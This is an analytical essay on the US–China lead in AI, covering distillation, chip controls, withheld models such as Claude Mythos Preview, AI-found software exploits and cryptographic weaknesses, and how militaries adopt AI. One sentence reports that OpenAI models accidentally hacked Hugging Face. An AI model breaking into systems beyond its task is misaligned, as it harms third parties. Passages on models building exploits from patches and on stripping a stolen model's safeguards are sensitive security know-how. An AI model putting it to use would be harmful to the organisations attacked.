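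Most estimates of the gap in general ability in 2026 fall between four and eight months. By late November the gap may have been growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, and the nine-month estimate depends on Chinese developers finding it harder to copy American ones.

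### How followers catch up

The leader has to find out what works, usually through many failed experiments. A follower can skip much of that by learning from the leader's finished model, papers or staff.

In distillation, each answer from the leader's model gives the follower a worked example that it would otherwise have to pay experts to write or discover through trial and error. Distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the leader's model, and it works less well if the developer hides the model's step-by-step reasoning. By itself, it leaves the follower some way behind the model it copied.

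American officials believe that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation (quoted in The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). A joint report of November 20 from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. Several Chinese laboratories deny it.

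It is much harder to establish how much distillation contributes than whether it happens. The White House claimed Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but some AI experts were sceptical, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation, since Kimi K3 is also a very large model, with 2.8 trillion weights. He notes that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Any distillation of Fable therefore produced no visible jump, although the trend may already include gains from earlier distillation.

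Stealing the leader's weights would close the gap much faster. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Mowshowitz guesses that the largest Claude models are about that size or bigger. A thief would have the leader's full model, including any reasoning that its developer hides from customers, and could remove its safeguards. The theft might also stay secret, because a state that stole a model for its own hackers or analysts would have no reason to submit it for benchmarking.

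The legal way to catch up is to use published research. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a paper describing its training. OpenAI had kept most of its method secret, so much of the help may have come from just knowing that the approach worked. After R1, other developers could start from DeepSeek's weights and paper. Anyone with enough chips can now at least match the best model available for download. Open-weight releases have also helped more Chinese companies get close to the front. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector but found that the model still lagged the American leaders.

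Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation every year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores about 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many, and scores about 139. Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months after R1, used only slightly more and scores 145. A country short of chips can therefore match last year's best models with far less hardware than it took to train them.

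### Chips and money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. These figures leave out state funding, which is considerable in China. Even so, the American lead is only months despite 23 times as much private investment. Most of the money pays for computing power, which companies can use to serve more customers as well as to build better models.

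The American government has tried to lengthen the lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips. The controls of October 2022 covered chips shipped to China, so Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

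The first reported effects came within days. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has also pushed back its releases and that Asian data centres now have spare computing power.

A lead can grow when the developer that is behind releases models less often, even if each new model is as good as it would have been. Suppose a developer's models are six months behind on the day they come out. If it releases one every six months, the gap grows from six months to 12 before the next release, and averages nine. With a year between releases, the gap grows to 18 months and averages 12. Kimi K3 fell behind in roughly this way. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September,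 as newer American models overtook it. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases, so China as a whole would lose less than three months on average, unless the rule slows them all down. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which would make it less vulnerable to American rules, but might reduce performance somewhat.

A statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises doubts about how much chip controls can do. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates were typically too high. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress.

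A chip like the Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 32,000 chips would take about three months to do 10²⁶ operations. That is expensive, but the largest American data centres hold several times as many chips. If a run of that size can produce a frontier model, controls that leave China with tens of thousands of good chips do not stop a Chinese developer with the necessary know-how from training one.

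But developers use chips for more than the final training run. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so chip controls are more likely to slow the search for new methods than to prevent any particular model. The controls are least effective when a follower can get the methods another way, which helps explain why Washington is now targeting distillation too. Anthropic supports tighter chip controls, so Kaplan had little to gain by admitting that frontier models need less computing power than people thought.

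### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Most estimates of the lead compare release dates, but a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Withholding a model keeps rivals from distilling it, and the company's own researchers can use it in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. CAISI included it in the July evaluation, with some of its safeguards switched off. In the test of building attacks on Chrome's software, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and the best American model on general sale scored 41 percent. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, so including it widens the gap on this test from 20 points to 36.

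That gap did not last long. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese models, and the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 far behind GPT-6 Astra in somewhat different tests. Still, limited release seems to have given outsiders about four months to find and fix flaws.

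The gap between release dates misstates the American lead if American and Chinese developers hold back their models for different lengths of time. If the public gap is G months, and American and Chinese developers delay release by U and C months, the real gap is G + U − C. With a public gap of six months and an American delay of three, the United States would be eight months ahead if the Chinese delay were one month, but only four months ahead if it were five. Nobody outside the companies knows the usual values of U and C, and they could change quickly as more developers decide that their models are dangerous or worth keeping for themselves.

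The public evidence suggests that American developers hold back more than Chinese ones do. Chinese companies have used open-weight releases to win users abroad, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks for extra safety tests, so the public estimates probably understate the American lead. But a Chinese model built for the army or the security services would not appear in these estimates, and CAISI has little ability to check for one. It tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still withholding it from the public, but downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website.

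## What has being first brought in hacking and code-breaking?

Most claims about what a lead in AI would bring are forecasts. These claims can be tested more directly in hacking and code-breaking, because twice in 2026 American companies had abilities in these fields that, as far as is publicly known, nobody else had.

### A model that Anthropic would not sell

Almost all software contains mistakes. Some of them are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. A working attack that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit. Few people can find serious vulnerabilities and build exploits for them, so even intelligence agencies have had a limited supply of both.

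Claude Mythos Preview could do much of this work with hardly any human help. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), after using it to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that builds a model good enough at programming will also get one that is good at hacking, even without intending to.

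Anthropic worried most about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to stop customers from misusing this ability, so it kept the model off general sale. Outsiders supported its claim that the model was too dangerous to sell, though the claim was also good advertising. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction was necessary. UK AISI provided better evidence when it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

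Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair their software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new organisations work in power, water and healthcare.

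### Thousands of flaws to repair

In a May 22 *Project Glasswing* update, Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most severe grades. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

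Anthropic doesn't say who graded the partners' 10,000 vulnerabilities, but its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some indication of how reliable the model's grading is. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in those projects as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's grading and it was wrong equally often, about 6,200 of their 10,000 vulnerabilities would be high or critical.

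Repairs took much longer. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, so the share was bound to rise. But maintainers needed two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies moved faster with their own code. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

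### How long the head start lasted

On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That month the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote of AI-powered attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

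The first comparable models arrived sooner than Anthropic had predicted. In July, OpenAI models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A single break-in is weak evidence of general ability because it also depends on the victim's defences. In August, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of how well models build working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI, too, at first gave only trusted testers access to the strongest abilities.

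Anthropic's public head start was therefore between four and five months. Its private head start was several weeks longer, because some partners were already using the model when Anthropic announced it. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged organisations to use this "defenders' window", a phrase from an open letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

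Suppose other attackers need *c* months to find a flaw that the leader has just found, and defenders need *r* months to repair it everywhere. If the leader keeps the flaw secret, it can exploit the flaw alone for at most *c* months. If it reports the flaw at once, defenders are safe if *r* is shorter than *c*, and otherwise they are exposed for *r* − *c* months. If *c* is four months, a browser that updates itself within three weeks is safe, but a hospital scanner that gets new software once a year could be exposed for eight months.

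Repairing a flaw can also make *c* much shorter, because attackers can compare the software before and after a patch, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 Firefox patches, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The repaired code was public for a median of 19 days before the repaired browser reached users.

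Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without giving it the source code. It built eight exploits that took full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of their devices. These tests left out some of the work of a real attack, such as finding targets and avoiding detection, and the Firefox tests covered only one component of the browser. Still, a state with a model like this could attack organisations that are slow to install patches, without knowing of any secret vulnerabilities.

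The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how a repair could go wrong once several companies had capable models. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it with help from OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The NSA recommended the patches on October 21, the day they came out, according to its *News & Highlights*. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation, so the defenders seem to have acted just in time.

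In the longer run, the same models might help defenders more than attackers. A software company can have a model check its code before anyone else sees it and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. That seems plausible for large software companies, which can pay for the checks and send out updates quickly, but less so for factories, power stations and hospitals, whose equipment often runs for years on software that its owners cannot easily change.

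### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that solving this problem for 2048-bit RSA, a method that protects online banking, would take many trillions of years. A mathematical shortcut could make that far quicker, and every system that used the method would then be vulnerable, however carefully it was programmed.

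The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could take such a shortcut through many common methods. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. Governments were already pressing organisations to adopt them before AI became a concern.

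*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check because it only sped up an attack that remained impractical. Even a computer-checked proof of such a result needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

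On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some of these problems, found by an unreleased Claude model. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The papers were not about RSA, though rumours spread at the end of November that an AI company had broken it, and Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent.

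The attack is nowhere near practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the outside experts who reviewed it, said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, against even the weakest versions of the two standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic nevertheless became somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. The reviewers advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer would break RSA far more easily.

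Governments were alarmed by different findings. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It called them, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other American agencies wrote that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, a security executive said the two statements were "answering different questions", since the NSA was also thinking about messages that adversaries might record now and read later.

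On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit. The companies told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders cannot check the findings as they could check the HAWK attack. The best public evidence is confirmation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which, as a government agency, has no shares to sell. The day after the announcement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges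 firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

### What a secret weakness is worth to a state

An intelligence agency that knew how to break a common encryption method could read messages without hacking the sender or the recipient. The victims would have no break-in to detect and no reason to change their encryption. The agency could also read old messages, since states already record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it one day. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) calls this practice "harvest now, decrypt later". A weakness in digital signatures might let the agency pass off harmful software as a genuine update.

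The value of this knowledge falls as organisations replace the weak method, but recordings of old messages remain readable. If a ministry changes its encryption at the end of 2030 and its messages stay sensitive for ten years, a rival with recordings could still learn something useful from them until the end of 2040. Forged signatures stop working as soon as systems no longer accept the old method. However, some equipment has its signature-checking method built in, which the NSA warned can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

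Much of the repair was already done when the news came out. Whitehouse said that 70 percent of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* puts the figure at 73 percent for human traffic reaching Cloudflare. But a few big companies can protect a large share of traffic by updating browsers and websites. A military radio or a bank's internal network adds little to the total and may be much harder to change. The US government has moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants organisations to finish the most urgent work by 2031 and the rest by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have newer systems and presumably understand the danger better, plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

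Four years is a long time to keep such a discovery exclusive. Two American companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, though they haven't disclosed whether they found the same weakness. With Chinese models only months behind, a Chinese developer could plausibly make a similar discovery well before 2030. The December announcement might help, since everyone now knows there is something to find. American officials predicted in their joint statement that adversaries and criminals would get these abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

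The NSA apparently tried to keep the knowledge within a small circle. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small teams to do such work, in close coordination with it. The companies replied in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appear to be continuing.

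### From secret flaws to power over others

In both cases, being first let Americans decide who could start repairs early. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June came from countries including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The Record reported that the United States also briefed the NCSC about the cryptographic discovery. Sharing such information brings influence, because an ally that gets months of warning has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever provides it. Anthropic, rather than the government, chose the Glasswing partners, but Washington's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon showed that the government was willing to make such decisions itself.

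The rest of the world also got some of the benefit. Chinese and Russian organisations use Linux and Firefox too, and the repairs protect them once installed. Each repair also removes a flaw that American spies might have used. Because everyone runs the same software, a government can hardly fix its own systems quietly and leave everyone else's unrepaired, even though that would give it the greatest advantage over its rivals.

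The lead may also have brought an advantage in attack, but this can only be inferred. There is no public evidence that any state used Mythos Preview or the December weaknesses against another, but such operations would be secret. The US government knew about the cryptographic weaknesses for some time before it spoke publicly, and it may or may not have used them.

Even a successful attack would not necessarily give a state much power over its victim. A government that threatens to shut down a rival's power grid has to make the threat believable without revealing so much about how it would get in that the rival can repair the flaw or disconnect the system. Secret flaws are therefore most useful for spying and for surprise attacks at the start of a war, and less useful for extracting concessions in peacetime. Spying can still help a government in negotiations if it learns what the other side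 would accept.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it argued that such abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". The evidence supports keeping a lead more than it supports the claim that the lead would be decisive. The United States led by a few months, and much of the value of that lead was that no rival had it. If a hostile state had built such a model first, it could have spent four or five months breaking into foreign networks through flaws that nobody else knew about, then left hidden ways back in that later patches would not remove.

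## Does the best model matter more than the widest use?

A small team at Anthropic could find thousands of software flaws with Mythos Preview before almost anyone else had learned to use the model. But most of what AI could do for a country depends on many more people using it. A hospital gains nothing from a model its doctors don't trust, and an army gains little from one its soldiers can't access in the field. Some scholars therefore expect the country that uses AI most widely to gain more power than the one that builds the best model.

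### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the main version of this view in a 2024 book. Most theories of technology and great powers focus on the moment of invention, according to the Elliott School's presentation of the book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding focuses instead on diffusion, especially of general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes these as technologies that keep improving, have many different uses across many industries, and bring their full benefit only when people change other things to suit them. Screws are used everywhere but don't qualify, because people use them only to fasten things.

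Electricity shows why a new technology can take so long to raise productivity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one big steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first industrial dynamos.

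If a technology takes forty years to produce its main benefits, a country gains little by inventing it three years before everyone else, and much more if its factories, railways and offices adopt it ten years sooner. Ding thinks early adoption depends much more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can install, adapt and repair the technology than on a few brilliant inventors.

Ding tests the theory on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent schools for its engineering elite, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain machines, and iron machinery spread through more of its trades. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. He credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American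 manufacturing helped by engineering schools that taught standard methods to many students.

In his third case, Japan didn't overtake the United States. By the late 1980s Japanese companies sold more semiconductors than American ones, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. But businesses across the American economy benefited more from computers than Japanese businesses did. Ding and Dafoe attribute this largely to American universities, which adjusted better to the demand for computing skills.

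Ding makes a fairly narrow claim. He asks how technology would have helped Britain to economic leadership if technology was the main cause. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he doesn't offer a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. His theory is therefore much more about productivity than about whether one government can coerce another.

Three cases are also very few, and a historian who already knows who won can choose which technology to count as important. The United States had a bigger population and home market than Britain, which would have helped it anyway. Economists even disagree about whether using electricity raised manufacturing productivity, and one study of five countries cast doubt on it. For AI, the clearest evidence against Ding would be a country with the best models pulling far ahead within a few years while using AI no more widely than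 its rivals.

### Electricity in the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe apply the theory to armies and navies, where they expect the effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad, slow and partly indirect. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany didn't fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. Experts also misjudged what electricity would be good for. Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to electrify his service, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", while magazines predicted electric death rays.

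The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to make it part of its operations. Captains had been masters of their ships at sea, and senior officers had good reason not to want radio because they saw that it would let people on land give them orders.

Much of electricity's military value came from its use in factories. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe conclude that armies backed by a strong civilian industry gain most from a general-purpose technology. Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on this, and its output of electricity per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

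Submarines spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. A navy could buy submarines without reorganising everything else it did. Some AI weapons could spread like the submarine, and most other military uses of AI like radio. Horowitz argued in 2018 that commercial AI might reach armies around the world quickly and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo was not enough to electrify an army. AI models have spread quickly since 2018, but it is less clear that armies have learned to use them as fast.

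### What armies do with frontier models

The American government and armed forces began using Claude in 2024, and it was the first frontier model that agencies used for classified work. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising the Pentagon's intelligence. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which drew on BBC reporting. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company*, a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline, reports that people familiar with the work called Claude a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information, including in operations against Iran.

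These accounts come mostly from anonymous former officials and contractors. They give no error rates and no comparison with analysts who worked without the model, so they show that the Pentagon valued Claude but not how much Claude affected the war.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is more informative. On February 27, 2026, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using it. On September 11 the department was still preparing to move its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It stopped using Claude about eight months after Hegseth's order, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that such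 tools are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon may have delayed partly because it was reluctant to give up a useful tool during a war. Even so, replacing one American model with others took about as long as the longer of the usual estimates of the time China needs to catch up with American models.

Far more people in the department use AI for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that began with Google's Gemini (Savage Minds, *Perilous Surrender*). By July 2 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users*). That is more than half of the roughly 3 million people who may use it, though the count presumably includes people who tried it only once. Officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

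A few units have measured how much time AI tools save them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported in November 2026 that an AI agent cut one cyber job from 100 hours to 15. A Pentagon task force built the agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. Another tool cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The head of the task force gave both figures, which don't show whether the work was as good as before or whether the soldiers used the spare time well. The task force's approach fits Ding's theory, because its members worked with cyber officers at Fort Campbell and then had those officers teach other units.

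Less is public about China's army. DeepSeek plays a part in modernising its healthcare, according to an American think tank cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security magazine.

### Why a new model takes so long to reach soldiers

American security agencies don't get early access to the newest models, and their procurement is slow, according to Kahl and Mitre in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Testing adds to the delay. The Pentagon spent months on security tests before it approved ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, and then only for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Developers release new models every few months, so soldiers are likely to get one that is no longer the best.

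The model then needs data, which armies keep in old systems that cannot easily exchange information, and under rules that limit who may see what. Combining the records can also create new secrets. In a Broadcom executive's example, reported by MeriTalk, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer would show an enemy where to attack. Officials therefore have to set a secrecy level for the model's answers as well as for the documents it reads.

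Many military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or field equipment, according to The Cipher Brief. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project on AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

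Commanders must also decide when an officer may act on a model's advice and who is responsible for mistakes. In January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. Such a strategy can shorten testing, but it won't make the data cleaner.

The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armies take years to absorb AI, but if both armies are equally slow, the leader keeps its lead. If the leader's model comes out L months before the follower's equivalent, and the leader's army takes R₁ months to put a model to use while the follower's takes R₂, the leader's army is ahead by L + R₂ − R₁ months. With a six-month lead in models and a 24-month delay on each side, it is still six months ahead. If the follower's army needs only 18 months, the advantage disappears, and if it needs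 12, the follower is six months ahead.

A country with a lead in models can keep it even if its military adopts them slowly, but can easily lose it if a rival's military adopts AI faster. It is hard to say whether the American or Chinese military is slower to adopt AI. Kahl and Mitre think that China has a structural advantage, because the state requires civilian companies to support the military. Ding and Dafoe emphasise civilian industry, which would favour the United States, provided that the Pentagon can stay on good terms with its suppliers.

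### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. For instance, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his colleagues want reformers to make the trials faster, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

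Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why such limits matter. If AI does a share p of a job s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 40 percent of the work at four times the old speed, for example, the whole job goes 1.4 times as fast. At this stage, wider use speeds up the job more than a better model does. A model that is twice as fast raises the overall gain only to 1.5 times, while using the original model for 60 percent of the work raises it to 1.8 times.

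Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Picking military targets is at least as dangerous, but the Pentagon was using Claude for related work in a war about two years after it first adopted the model. Governments evidently accept risks in war that a hospital would not, so the lag may be much shorter for military uses, which matter most to this argument.

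Kapoor and his colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those with answers that are easy to check, where AI has made rapid progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. If the gap lasts, people will still have to do the less defined parts of most jobs, and p will stay well below 1.

### What the economic figures show

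Leading in AI models doesn't automatically bring wide use at home. The United States has the best models, but The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranked it 24th in the world for AI adoption in April 2026, at 28 percent. Singapore was at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 54. Ding's theory doesn't imply that Singapore will overtake the United States, because a country of about six million people cannot become a great power by using AI more.

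Adoption surveys don't show who gains most from AI, since people can use a technology widely and still use it badly. In Germany, the share of manufacturing horsepower that came from electricity rose from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933. American manufacturers electrified at a similar rate but stayed more productive, because German manufacturers fitted electricity into their factories less efficiently.

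National productivity statistics are not much help yet either. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains showed up years later. A country could be building toward a large advantage in AI now that its growth figures don't yet show.

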